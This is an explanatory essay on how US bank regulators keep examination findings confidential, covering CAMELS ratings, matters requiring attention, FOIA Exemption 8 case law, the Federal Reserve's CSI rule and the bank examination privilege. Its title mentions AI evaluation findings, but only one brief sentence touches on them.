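# Confidential supervisory information in banking, and whether AI evaluation findings should be treated the same way

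## What bank examiners find, and why it is kept secret

Confidential supervisory information (CSI) is the non-public information that a bank regulator creates or obtains while supervising a bank, and anything derived from it. In the United States it includes the reports that government examiners write about a bank, the scores they give it and the faults they tell it to fix. The bank can read most of this but may not pass it on, because the findings belong to the regulator. Much other information about American banks is public, so the secrecy mainly protects the government's opinion of the bank. Government institutes and outside organisations now examine AI models too, which raises a similar question about who controls the findings.

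### Who examines, and what they produce

Several agencies examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, examines national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, examines state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. It supervised 2,700 institutions in March 2026, according to the OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a rule the two agencies issued in August. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state-chartered banks that are members, and the holding companies that own banks. State banking departments also examine the banks they charter, sometimes jointly with a federal agency. Credit unions have their own federal regulator. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial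 Institutions Are Rated* (2026) puts the total at more than 8,500 institutions.

An examination is an inspection of a bank's books, risks and management, and the FDIC's smaller banks go through one every 12 or 18 months. Margaret Tahyar, a banking lawyer, told a House subcommittee in *Regulatory Overreach* (2025) that the first formal American system began in New York in 1829, and that early twentieth-century examiners looked largely at the size of a bank's reserves and the duration of its loans. Later examiners also judge a bank's governance, its controls and the quality of its managers, which leaves much more room for opinion.

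The main product of a bank examination is a written report. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, wrote in *Application and Modification of Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act* (1995) that the report covers the loan portfolio, the strength of management, and whatever needs correcting. It is not an audit, and it often includes preliminary analysis. The bank receives the report, and the agency keeps the supporting material. Some agencies call these the "open" and "closed" portions.

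The report comes with a CAMELS rating, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners grade the bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give the whole bank a composite grade. Regulators adopted the system in 1979 and added the final S in 1996. Under the current text, examiners are to give management "special consideration" in the composite. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the council that coordinates the agencies reported that management had been the most influential component in ratings from 2000 to 2025, particularly in recent years. The council proposed deleting the special consideration and took comments until August, but for now a bank's overall grade still depends heavily on what examiners think of the people running it.

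Examiners also write up particular faults. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is a written finding that tells a bank to correct a weakness, short of a formal order. Under the August rule the OCC and the FDIC may issue one in two situations:

- The bank has departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and the lapse has materially harmed its finances, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
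- The bank has actually violated a banking or banking-related law or regulation.

Anything milder becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank has no duty to act on. The rule takes effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026). A formal enforcement order, the step above an MRA, is legally binding, and the agencies normally publish it.

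Even the instructions for writing these findings were secret until this August, when the OCC released its internal manual on MRAs alongside the new rule, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

### Three kinds of information

Suppose a bank has lent heavily against office buildings that are now half empty. It gives the examiner its loan files, which include the borrowers' names and finances. The examiner reads a sample, concludes that the bank has been slow to admit its losses, marks asset quality down to 3 and writes an MRA. The bank's published quarterly figures, meanwhile, show that it holds a lot of property loans. Outsiders have very different access to the loan files, the examiner's conclusions and the published figures, even though all three concern the same buildings.

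Much of the information about a bank is public. *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules* (2013), an article in the Federal Reserve System periodical Community Banking Connections, suggests what a bank can offer someone who asks for its examination report: the quarterly "Call Report" of its finances, a standard performance report, any securities filings, its public file on community lending, and any formal enforcement orders. The bank may not reveal its CAMELS rating without permission, even to a prospective buyer or an insurer writing a liability policy for its directors. If federal and state agencies examined the bank together, they own the report jointly, and the bank needs permission from both.

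The academic literature that the council reviewed for its Federal Register notice indicates that CAMELS ratings contain information not readily available from balance sheets or other public material. This finding supports arguments both for and against publishing the ratings, because investors and depositors would have reason to use them and a bad rating could do damage.

### The reasons given for secrecy

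The oldest reason for secrecy is the fear of a run. Depositors can withdraw much of a bank's money on demand, but the bank has lent much of it out for years. A depositor who reads that examiners have rated the bank 4 has a reason to withdraw, and to do so before everyone else. If enough depositors do this, the bank must sell assets quickly, perhaps at a loss, and can fail when it might have recovered. ACUS also lists less dramatic harms, such as volatile funding costs and reduced access to credit, and notes that trouble at one bank can spread to others. Regulators also worry that the public would overreact to incomplete findings.

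Deposit insurance weakens the argument that secrecy prevents runs, since a fully insured depositor has little reason to run. Tahyar argues that secrecy has spread far beyond its original purpose, which she dates to the era before deposit insurance. But many deposits exceed the insured limit. The OCC and FDIC point to March 2023, when several banks with assets of $100 billion or more, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed after heavy withdrawals of uninsured deposits. The episode shows that runs still happen and that confidential ratings do not prevent them, since those depositors had no published CAMELS rating to react to.

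A second argument for secrecy is that a bank can admit a weakness early to an examiner who will not publish it, but has reason to be guarded with one who might. The Bank Policy Institute, American Bankers Association and U.S. Chamber of Commerce made this case in July in the *Brief of the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association* (2026), which predicts that without reliable confidentiality both banks and examiners would "sanitize their discussions" and avoid creating written records.

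The best-known reply to the cooperation argument comes from Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright's separate opinion in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Heimann* (1978), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Wright thought the argument had "very limited force". Examiners of national banks can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the banks pay for the examinations, so a bank that refuses to cooperate mostly makes its own examination more expensive. He added that overemphasising good relations between a regulator and the firms it regulates can defeat the purpose of regulation. This seems right about documents and answers to direct questions. It is less convincing about a worry that a bank's treasurer mentions before any examiner has thought to ask, because compulsion works poorly when examiners don't know what to demand.

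The third reason for secrecy is that it helps examiners be candid. Their reports are supposed to alert management to problems as early as possible, so they have to write down concerns before they have complete proof. An examiner who expects a draft to appear in the newspaper will probably hedge or wait. On the other hand, some exposure might improve the work. Tahyar thinks examiners' judgements have become so discretionary that they need more accountability, but even she does not want recent reports released. She would start by releasing detailed aggregate data and reports that are at least 35 years old.

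Publishing good ratings might also mislead depositors. If a federal agency publicly graded a bank 1, they might take the grade for a promise, stop paying attention to the bank's condition, and expect the government to repay them in full if it failed. This is easy to imagine, but the argument is less established than the others. ACUS did not include it when listing the purposes that secrecy was generally thought to serve.

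These four reasons are empirical predictions about how depositors, bankers and examiners would behave if findings became public. Any of them could be wrong, or could hold for a rating but not for a ten-year-old report. ACUS also lists the privacy of borrowers, which does not depend on these predictions. A borrower has an interest in keeping her finances private whether or not disclosure would cause a run on the bank, and an agency can often protect that interest by redacting names and identifying details.

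The predictions are hard to test, partly because of the secrecy. Outside researchers cannot see examination reports, even very old ones, and Tahyar points out that outsiders cannot replicate the studies that insiders do with confidential data. The findings that regulators publish, such as stress test results, offer some indirect evidence.

### Exemption 8 and the Heimann case

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 8 covers matters "contained in or related to examination, operating, or condition reports" that a regulator of financial institutions prepares, uses or has others prepare for it. ACUS notes that it is the only exemption specific to an industry or agency, apart from one for geological information. Exemption 8 permits an agency to withhold records but does not require it to. Separate agency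 rules prevent banks from disclosing examination information.

Congress heard most of the familiar reasons for secrecy before it passed the law. In July 1964 Robert Bloom, chief counsel to the Comptroller of the Currency, told a Senate subcommittee that releasing detailed information to "an unsophisticated public" could cause unwarranted runs. He also said it would be unfair to banks in competition, jeopardise the privacy of bank officials, and make bankers reluctant to cooperate. The committee reports that followed were brief and mainly cited the "security" and "integrity" of financial institutions. Federal deposit insurance was about thirty years old by then, so Congress evidently did not think insurance had solved the problem of runs.

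Those two words mattered a decade later. In late 1974 the Comptroller's office began a pilot survey of New England banks to see whether they obeyed the Truth in Lending Act, a 1968 law that requires lenders to disclose credit terms to consumers. It sent questionnaires to 27 of the region's 186 national banks and found substantial noncompliance. The Comptroller published the general results without naming the banks. In May 1976 Consumers Union, a non-profit that advises consumers, asked for the banks' submissions and the agency's analysis of them, saying it did not want customers' names. The Comptroller refused, and Consumers Union sued.

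It argued that Congress had wanted to prevent bank runs, which badly explained credit terms do not cause. Examinations for compliance with consumer law did not exist in 1966, so Exemption 8 could not have been written with them in mind. The D.C. Circuit still ruled for the Comptroller. Courts normally read FOIA exemptions narrowly, but the judges held that Congress had chosen a "particularly broad, all-inclusive definition" here and that the documents fitted it exactly. They agreed that the exemption's primary purpose was to prevent runs, but found a secondary purpose of protecting the relationship between banks and their supervisors. They thought that releasing examination reports "of any type" could lead to the same harms.

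The court offered no evidence for that last step, and it is the weakest part of the opinion. A House committee had concluded in 1977 that disclosing such violations would endanger a bank only "in very unusual cases". Wright found the legislative history inconclusive and thought secrecy might be slowing compliance with the lending law. He still voted with the majority, because the wording was clear and Congress might have wanted a bright-line rule that judges should not blur. The court in Heimann therefore decided what the exemption covers without establishing that disclosure would do harm.

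Later courts also read the exemption broadly. An appeals court said in 1980 that it gives "absolute protection regardless of the circumstances" in which the regulator obtained or prepared a report, a line the Department of Justice quotes in its guide to the exemption. Judges have applied it to follow-up correspondence, debt collectors and banks that no longer exist. Courts in Washington, D.C., apply it to facts as well as opinions, although some district courts elsewhere have refused to protect purely factual material. In 1995, ACUS accepted the exemption for open banks but urged Congress to lift it for failed banks, where a run is no longer possible and taxpayers may have paid for the losses.

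In 2016, Congress made a more general change, requiring agencies using nearly any FOIA exemption to also show that they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, and to consider releasing part of a record. The D.C. Circuit applied this to Exemption 8 in *Leopold v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed wanted a redacted copy of a thousand-page report on HSBC's controls against money laundering, which an independent monitor had written in 2015 after the bank settled criminal charges. Everyone eventually agreed that the report fell within the exemption, but the court held that this was no longer enough and sent the case back for the government to explain the harm.

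The resulting case, *Leopold v. Department of Justice* (2026), tested the traditional reasons unusually directly. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the redacted report himself. He thought a few passages might help criminals find weak spots, but that further redactions would deal with them. He also found that the government had not explained why ten-year-old failings would still hurt public confidence, the concern closest to the original fear of runs. He nevertheless let the government withhold the whole report, accepting a version of the cooperation argument that applied to foreign regulators instead of bankers. They had shared information on a promise of confidentiality, and releasing any of the report would damage future monitors' relations with them. The plaintiffs have appealed, and the case was still before the D.C. Circuit in late July,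 when the bank trade groups filed their brief.

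## The Federal Reserve's rule on who owns and who may see a finding

The requirement to foresee harm, which decided the Leopold case, binds an agency that is answering a FOIA request. It does not help a bank that wants to discuss its own examination. Each agency has a separate rule for that. The Federal Reserve's is Part 261 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020). It applies to every institution the Federal Reserve supervises, including holding companies and the American branches of foreign banks. The OCC and the FDIC have their own rules and proposed this summer to loosen them, with comments due on 5 October, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026).

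Part 261 covers FOIA requests in one subpart and the controlled sharing of CSI in another, and each puts the burden of justification on a different party. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors can normally refuse a FOIA request only if it foresees harm from disclosure. A person who asks the Board for permission to use CSI or pass it on must show a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality, and the Board can refuse without showing that disclosure would do any damage.

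### What counts as CSI

The Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information that falls within Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act. This includes whatever the Board or a regional Reserve Bank creates or obtains in supervising, investigating or taking enforcement action against an institution, and "any information derived from or related to such information". The examples in the Code of Federal Regulations include examination reports, supervisory assessments and ordinary supervisory correspondence. A matter requiring attention (MRA) is plainly CSI, and so is an examiner's email requesting the records behind it.

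Any part of a document that contains or would reveal CSI is also CSI, no matter who holds the document. If a bank's board minutes include a paragraph about an MRA, that paragraph is CSI even though the rest of the minutes may not be.

Exemption 8 let an agency refuse a request in Heimann, but Part 261 uses the same broad wording to determine what a bank is forbidden to disclose.

"Related to" is the broadest phrase in the definition of confidential supervisory information (CSI). In the notice accompanying its final rule, the Federal Reserve (2020) rejected a complaint that the phrase was vague, replying that it had always been part of the definition and that the Board knew of no problems with it in practice. This is a weak defence, since the Board had received only 15 comment letters on the whole proposal and several objected to the definition's scope. In January 2026 the Board's own vice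 chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued that broad CSI designations can impede useful coordination and risk-sharing, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

One commenter proposed a much narrower definition of CSI, covering only information that the Board had clearly designated as CSI and believed the public would not properly evaluate or understand. The Federal Reserve answered that this was inconsistent with Exemption 8 and with the need for candour between banks and examiners, and that there is no objective measure of what the public would properly understand. The last point is fair, but it applies only to the second condition. Examiners can easily mark a document "confidential", and doing so would have made it clear to banks which documents were covered.

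Another commenter asked the Board to state the rule's objectives in the text, along with the harm it is meant to prevent. The Board thought a broad statement unnecessary. The rule therefore doesn't give any of the usual reasons for secrecy, such as preventing runs or encouraging candour, as an aim. A bank unsure whether the rule covers a document can't decide by asking whether disclosure would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

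### The bank's own documents

The definition of CSI excludes final enforcement orders and other material that a statute requires the agencies to publish. It also excludes documents that a bank prepares for its own business purposes, provided that the bank holds them and they do not include CSI. Copies of those documents in the Federal Reserve's files are still CSI. *10 Key Takeaways from the Federal Reserve’s Final Rule on CSI*, a memorandum by De Ghenghi, Guynn, Tahyar and colleagues at the law firm Davis Polk, lists the exclusion for business documents first, because banks had worried that giving a memo to an examiner would turn the original into CSI.

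Suppose a bank gives examiners its loan file on an office building. Part 261 doesn't stop the bank from showing its own copy to a potential buyer of the loan, but the Federal Reserve can refuse to release the copy it holds.

The wording is circular, however. The exclusion covers only documents that contain no CSI, and CSI includes anything "related to" supervisory information. In ordinary English, a loan file is related to an examiner's criticism of the loan, so under a literal reading the file would be CSI and the exclusion would have little effect.

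The Federal Reserve's June 2019 proposal, *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, was worse than the final rule. It defined confidential supervisory information (CSI) to include any part of an internal document that would "refer to" CSI, and the exclusion for internal business documents did not apply to anything that met the definition. Commenters feared that any internal document could become CSI regardless of its contents. The Federal Reserve agreed that the draft was unclear. It dropped "refer to", rearranged the definition, and explained that it did not intend to cover internal business documents merely because the Federal Reserve held copies. A sensible reading of the exclusion therefore depends as much on this explanation as on the text of the regulation.

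The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Regarding Availability of Information* (1997) excluded from CSI any documents that an institution had prepared for its own business purposes and still held, with no proviso about their contents. On its own, that exclusion would have covered the paragraph in the directors' minutes. But the 1997 definition of CSI also included any information "derived from, related to, or contained in" examination reports, so the two provisions conflicted. The current text resolves the conflict in the Board's favour.

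A bank that receives a finding often responds by writing documents, such as a new policy or a project plan, that don't mention the finding or the Federal Reserve. A commenter asked the Board to clarify whether these "business as usual" documents are confidential supervisory information. The Board declined because such documents vary so much, and left banks to work it out case by case with their supervisors.

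### The ownership clause

All confidential supervisory information (CSI) "remains the property of the Board" of Governors of the Federal Reserve, including a bank's own copy of its examination report. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody who has CSI may disclose it, or use it for an unauthorised purpose, without prior written permission from the Board's General Counsel, unless another part of the rule allows it. A similar ban applies to the Board's own staff.

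The Federal Reserve's claim to own CSI predates its 2020 rule, which extended the ban on unauthorised use to everyone. The 1997 text prohibited banks from disclosing CSI, but its separate ban on unauthorised use applied only to people who had obtained CSI by special request. Commenters objected that bank employees work with findings for years and for many purposes, and might break the new rule by accident. The Federal Reserve replied that any necessary or appropriate business use is authorised, and that it needed the ban to stop people from using its information for personal gain. A ban on disclosure alone would not cover an employee who reads a bad examination report and sells her shares in the bank without telling anyone what she read.

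The 1997 text was stricter in other ways. It banned personal copies outright, and it banned taking CSI off the premises unless the regulation or the Board allowed it. But it let recipients publish statistics that revealed nothing about any individual or company. The current clause has none of these provisions.

In practice, ownership determines whose consent is needed to release a finding. A bank cannot waive the secrecy of a finding about itself, even a favorable one. The Board can release a finding without the bank's agreement, because a federal statute lets it disclose examination reports to any person it "determines to be proper". One commenter wanted the Board to release CSI only where withholding it would be manifestly contrary to the public interest, and another wanted banks to have a say before the Board gave CSI to litigants. The Board rejected both proposals, though it said it might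 ask for a bank's views in a particular case. The rule therefore protects the Board's control over its findings much more than it protects a bank's privacy.

### Who may see a finding without special permission

The Board or a Reserve Bank may give an institution the CSI that concerns it, and the institution may then share it with several kinds of recipient. The current conditions for sharing are in the Code of Federal Regulations. The earlier ones come from the Federal Reserve's 2019 proposal and from De Ghenghi and colleagues.

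| Recipient | Conditions since October 2020 | Earlier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Directors, officers and employees of the institution and its affiliates | The disclosure is necessary or appropriate for business purposes | Among affiliates, only the parent holding company |
| Outside lawyers and auditors | The disclosure is necessary or appropriate for their legal or auditing work | Access only on the institution's premises, with no copies |
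| Firms that work for those lawyers and auditors | A written agreement to respect the Board's ownership and to use the CSI only for that work | General Counsel's permission |
| Other service providers, such as consultants, contractors and technology companies | A written contract for services; a need for the CSI in providing them; a written agreement to respect the Board's ownership and to use the CSI only under the contract; an entry in the institution's log | General Counsel's permission |
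| The FDIC, the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the institution's state supervisor | The CSI is in the institution's own business documents, and a designated Reserve Bank employee agrees that the agency has a legitimate interest in it | General Counsel's permission |

Most of these conditions are looser than those the Federal Reserve proposed in 2019, although the one for other agencies is tighter. The proposal would have let employees of affiliates see CSI only if they needed it for their "official duties", required lawyers and auditors to sign detailed agreements, and required banks to get approval from their main contact at the Reserve Bank before showing CSI to a consultant. After receiving comments, the Federal Reserve adopted the OCC's looser test for employees. It also dropped the agreements for lawyers and auditors, who had pointed out that they already had professional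 duties of confidentiality, and replaced prior approval for consultants with a log.

A commenter suggested the log, which should let the bank identify the actual CSI that each service provider received. The Federal Reserve can ask to see it. The log also covers temporary and contract workers. Several commenters wanted the Board to treat these workers as employees, since they often do the same jobs, but the Board refused. A bank therefore needs a written agreement before it shows a finding to a contractor, even one who works alongside the employees handling it.

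A bank may share its own papers with certain other agencies, such as committee minutes that mention a finding, if its Reserve Bank contact approves. The contact can approve whole categories of these papers on a recurring basis. The permission does not cover the examination report itself, although the 2019 proposal would have let a bank share that too with the contact's approval. The Federal Reserve considers it its own job to send reports to other regulators, and its staff may do so with or without a request. Banks asked the Board to drop the approval requirement because their other regulators routinely ask for minutes, but the Board kept it to check that each agency received only what was relevant to its work. The Board also refused to add foreign bank supervisors and state insurance regulators to the list of permitted agencies.

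Banks may not compare findings with each other either. The Federal Reserve sometimes conducts "horizontal" reviews of the same business line or control at several banks. Commenters argued that the banks would improve faster if they could share the results. The Federal Reserve objected that competitors might misuse market-sensitive information and that feedback tailored to one bank might mislead another. It pointed instead to its semi-annual report on supervision, which describes general themes from examinations. The concern about misuse is easy to understand, but the concern about misleading other banks is less persuasive, because the other banks in the review would have their own feedback to compare, and compliance staff presumably know that banks differ.

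### How to ask for permission

Everyone else must write to the General Counsel explaining why they want to see, use or disclose the CSI, and the General Counsel can ask for more information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she may approve the request, with or without conditions, if the need is substantial enough to outweigh confidentiality and approval is consistent with the Board's supervisory responsibilities and policies. The provision contains no deadline for her answer and no appeal procedure, whereas a FOIA requester should normally get an answer within 20 working days and can appeal a refusal.

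Police forces, prosecutors and most other government bodies follow a similar process. They must identify the information they want, explain why they cannot get it from the bank or another source, state the legal purpose, and promise not to pass it on without permission. Litigants must meet more requirements, and people who receive subpoenas for CSI have special duties. Suspicious activity reports, in which banks alert the government to possible crimes, are almost entirely off limits, and the Board will not release one to a private requester.

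The Board does not seem to have expected many requests. It estimated that the rule's reporting, record-keeping and disclosure requirements would take all respondents together about 134 hours a year. If that work fell only on the roughly 2,925 small bank holding companies the Board counted, it would come to less than three minutes each. Most of them probably never make a request, but the estimate doesn't show whether they have no reason to disclose anything or assume the Board would refuse.

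### Disclosure as theft

The ownership clause also supports a theory of criminal liability. A federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 641, punishes anyone who steals or "knowingly converts" a record or thing of value belonging to the United States or one of its agencies, and anyone who conveys or disposes of one without authority. Under this theory, an examination finding is the Board's property, so a bank officer who gives it to an outsider without permission has conveyed that property without authority. The theory holds even if the officer obtained the finding lawfully, because the bank never owned it. According to De Ghenghi and colleagues, the OCC and the FDIC take a similar view of the statute.

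The theory fits handing over an examination report better than it fits repeating what the report says. The report is a record that belongs to the Board, so handing it over is somewhat like handing over other Board property. Repeating its contents is further from ordinary theft, because the Board still has the report and has lost only its control over who knows what is in it. A prosecutor would therefore have to argue that this control, or the information itself, is a "thing of value".

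A commenter told the Board that the possibility of prosecution discouraged bank employees from sharing useful information with colleagues and advisers. De Ghenghi and colleagues agreed that it had a chilling effect, because CSI was defined so broadly and the permissions to share it were so limited. The Board replied that the new permissions were broad enough to remove the problem, and that nobody would face prosecution under the statute for disclosing CSI without criminal intent, for instance by accident. It said prosecution might be appropriate if somebody intended to steal or knowingly convert the information, and that it would cooperate with investigators. It cited appeals court decisions going back to 1979.

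De Ghenghi and colleagues welcomed the Board's assurance as much-needed clarity, and it does cover the misaddressed email. It is less clear whether it protects an officer who deliberately gives a buyer a document, wrongly thinking that it is the bank's own and not CSI. The Board's emphasis on intent suggests that she is safe. But its only example was an inadvertent disclosure, and it declined in the same notice to say when documents written in response to a finding count as CSI. The assurance also appears in the Board's explanation of the rule, not in the regulation, and the Justice Department, not the Board, brings prosecutions. A cautious lawyer would probably still tell her to ask before sharing the document.

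The OCC may be moving away from threatening criminal penalties. Its 2026 proposal would delete the references to them from its rule, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*. The proposal would not change the statute.

### A worked example

Suppose the Federal Reserve supervises a bank that belongs to a holding company and rents its servers from a cloud supplier. Examiners find that the bank takes three months to install urgent security updates, and they send it an MRA. The bank might now want to tell several people about the finding.

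The bank may tell its parent holding company about the finding. The holding company is an affiliate, and its directors and officers have an obvious business reason to know that a subsidiary is easy to hack. If a sister company runs technology for the whole group, the bank may also tell the relevant people at that company. Before 2020, it would have needed permission to tell the sister company.

The outside auditor may see the MRA if doing so is necessary or appropriate for the audit, which seems likely if the servers run the bank's accounting systems. The bank can email the letter. Under the old rule, the auditor would have had to read it at the bank and leave without a copy.

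Before showing the MRA to its cloud supplier, the bank needs a contract with the supplier, a written agreement that restricts what the supplier does with the CSI, and an entry in the log. The disclosure must also be necessary for the supplier's work, whereas for lawyers and auditors the test is "necessary or appropriate". If the bank can solve the problem by telling the supplier to install updates within a week, the supplier doesn't need to know that an examiner was involved. It probably does need to see the MRA if it has to help write the formal response.

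A merger partner may not see the MRA without the General Counsel's written permission, even if it signs a confidentiality agreement. This is awkward because a buyer has a strong interest in the bank's security problems and will have to fix them. A commenter argued in 2019 that the ban made it harder for buyers to understand a bank's weaknesses and plan for them. The Federal Reserve did not dispute this, but answered that the proposal had not covered mergers and that the agencies should deal with the question consistently.

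The bank may not tell its outside shareholders either. The Board refused a commenter's request for an exception for disclosures that securities law requires. A bank that thinks it has such a duty must therefore ask the General Counsel before it mentions the MRA, even if it must disclose the underlying facts.

The bank may not tell a journalist about a finding either. If she asks whether it has received an MRA on cyber security, the bank should avoid even a truthful "no", since that would probably also reveal something about its supervision. She can send the Board a FOIA request combined with a request for discretionary release. The FOIA request would be subject to Exemption 8, and the request for discretionary release would have to meet the substantial need test. The Code of Federal Regulations also states explicitly that the Board does not normally disclose CSI to the public.

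The bank may instead be able to describe the weakness without mentioning the finding, depending largely on where its information comes from. Suppose the bank's internal auditors had reported the slow updates in January, two months before the examiners arrived. The bank prepared that report for its own business, and it contains no CSI. The bank may therefore give it to the merger partner or describe its contents to shareholders, even though the examiners' copy is CSI. The bank should first check that nobody has added a note about the examination to the report.

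Now suppose the bank learned of the problem only from the MRA. If it tells a buyer that updates take three months, it is repeating what the examiners told it, which is information "derived from" CSI. The bank could hire a security firm to measure the delay again and rely on that report instead, but because the MRA prompted the report, it would be among the response documents that the Board refused to classify in advance. On this reading, a bank that finds its own faults can speak about them more freely than a bank that needed an examiner to find them. That might encourage banks to look harder, although the Board did not give this as a reason for the rule. The rule may also leave buyers and investors knowing least about the banks with the poorest internal controls.

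The bank could still reveal the finding without naming it if it has never commented on its software updates, then publishes the January audit report with a promise to fix everything by the date in the MRA. The rule covers any portion of a document that "would reveal" CSI, but it does not specify how easily a reader must be able to infer the CSI. The bank can ask its supervisors at the Reserve Bank about a doubtful document, so the people who wrote the finding will often help decide what the bank can say about the facts behind it.

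## How courts treat examination findings in lawsuits

A merger partner or a journalist needs the regulator's permission to see an examination finding, but someone suing the bank can also ask a judge. During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena documents from outsiders. A party that defies a judge's discovery order risks contempt of court. The main exception to discovery is for privileged documents, which a party may withhold even though they are relevant.

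A litigant who wants examination documents often has to ask the regulator first. *An Examination of the Bank-Examination Privilege (III)* (2022), a post on the legal blog Presnell on Privileges, describes a lawsuit in which a bank told the plaintiffs that the Federal Reserve had demanded that it withhold certain documents. The plaintiffs sent the Federal Reserve a formal request, known as a Touhy request after a Supreme Court case about agency disclosure rules. The Federal Reserve refused, claiming that the documents were irrelevant and that the plaintiffs could prove their case with other evidence. A judge would also consider relevance and the availability of other evidence, but would have no stake in keeping the documents secret.

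### The Fleet case and the reasons for a privilege

The bank examination privilege is a qualified right of bank regulators to keep their supervisory opinions out of lawsuits. Judges developed it case by case. Most later courts have followed the version that Judge Douglas Ginsburg (1992) set out for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency*.

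Shareholders had sued Fleet/Norstar Financial Group, a bank holding company. They claimed that between September 1989 and April 1990 its executives had propped up the share price by playing down losses on New England real estate. Fleet's reported nonperforming loans and leases then more than doubled from the last quarter of 1989 to the first quarter of 1990. The shareholders wanted the examination reports, which they thought would show Fleet's true condition and what the executives knew about it. Fleet refused, citing the regulators' confidentiality rules. The OCC and the Federal Reserve also refused, and the shareholders subpoenaed both agencies.

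The trial judge ordered the agencies to hand over any reports they had already given Fleet, along with the factual parts of the examiners' notes from interviews with Fleet's staff. He found the secrecy troubling because "everybody has it at the bank, except the shareholders." He said the agencies could stop sending reports to banks if they disliked the result.

Ginsburg held that this was a legal error. A regulator sends a bank its report so that the bank can answer the criticisms and fix the problems. If sending the report weakened the privilege, the privilege would soon be worthless. He was surely right that examiners cannot correct a bank without telling it what is wrong. But the trial judge correctly noticed that the privilege hides a warning from investors but not from the executives they accuse of ignoring it.

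Ginsburg justified the privilege by arguing that bank supervision works mainly through conversation. Examiners comment, the bank responds, and they usually settle their differences without a formal order. In 1991 the OCC issued 83 cease-and-desist orders while supervising about 3,800 national banks. Ginsburg also made the familiar argument that bankers and examiners are less candid if outsiders can read what they write. For this he cited earlier court decisions but no evidence about how bankers or examiners behave. The Heimann court had done much the same with FOIA Exemption 8 fourteen years earlier.

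The bank examination privilege is much narrower than FOIA's Exemption 8. It protects opinions and recommendations but not purely factual material, and a court can override it for good cause. Courts in Washington, D.C., let agencies use Exemption 8 to withhold facts as well. A shareholder who sues can therefore obtain parts of an examination file that a journalist using FOIA cannot.

Suppose a report states that a borrower is ninety days behind on a $20 million loan and that the bank's reserve for losses is too small. The missed payments are a fact, while the comment on the reserve is an opinion that may be more useful to shareholders alleging fraud. If executives read that comment and then told investors that the reserve was ample, it is evidence of what they knew, even if the examiner was wrong. The privilege therefore tends to cover the evidence these plaintiffs most want, and they must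 show good cause to get it.

Ginsburg upheld the order for the factual parts of the interview notes. He sent the dispute over the reports back to the trial judge, who had not made clear what he had considered. A year later, in *Schreiber v. Society for Savings Bancorp*, the D.C. Circuit added that a judge may not find a document privileged solely because the Federal Reserve's regulations classify it as confidential supervisory information. Much of the information that a bank may not disclose voluntarily is therefore open to discovery.

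### Balancing the factors: Franklin National Bank

The test for good cause comes from a 1979 ruling by Jack Weinstein, a trial judge in New York, in *In re Franklin National Bank Securities Litigation*. Franklin was the twentieth-largest bank in the country nine months before it collapsed in 1974. The FDIC, which was winding it up, sued the bank's officers, directors and auditors, and the main defendants brought claims against the regulators. The FDIC then asked the court to override the privilege of another bank regulator, the OCC, and make it produce its reports from fifteen examinations of Franklin.

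Weinstein listed five factors, while noting that they were only some of those that might matter. He did not work through them in order, but his reasons bear on each:

- **The relevance of the evidence.** Franklin's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, faced a claim of negligence. If government examiners had looked at the same loans and missed the same weaknesses, that would help the auditors' defence. The reports also described how closely the outside directors had supervised the bank.
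- **The availability of other evidence.** Weinstein thought there was no good substitute for a record that examiners had made at the time. The principal figures in a parallel criminal case were invoking their right not to testify.
- **The seriousness of the litigation.** Franklin's failure had threatened the national economy, and the public had an interest in learning why supervision had not prevented it.
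- **The government's role.** The OCC was defending itself against a claim of negligent regulation. Weinstein thought it would be unfair for the agency to hide evidence of what it had known.
- **The risk of making officials timid.** He thought the government exaggerated this. Releasing reports in one unusual case did not mean releasing them in every case, and the OCC had itself begun moving material from the confidential section of its reports into the section that banks could read.

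There was also no danger of a run, since the bank had been closed for five years. Weinstein ordered the OCC to produce the reports under a protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with documents they receive.

Every factor favoured disclosure in Franklin, so the case gives little guidance for cases where the factors conflict. Suppose a property developer sues a healthy bank for breaking a promise to lend, and wants last year's examination report to show that the bank was short of capital. The report is relevant, but the bank's own board papers may prove the same point, the dispute matters mainly to the two parties, and the regulator has done nothing wrong. The court would probably deny the request. If the board papers were missing, the outcome would be hard to predict, because Weinstein did not say how much weight each factor should carry.

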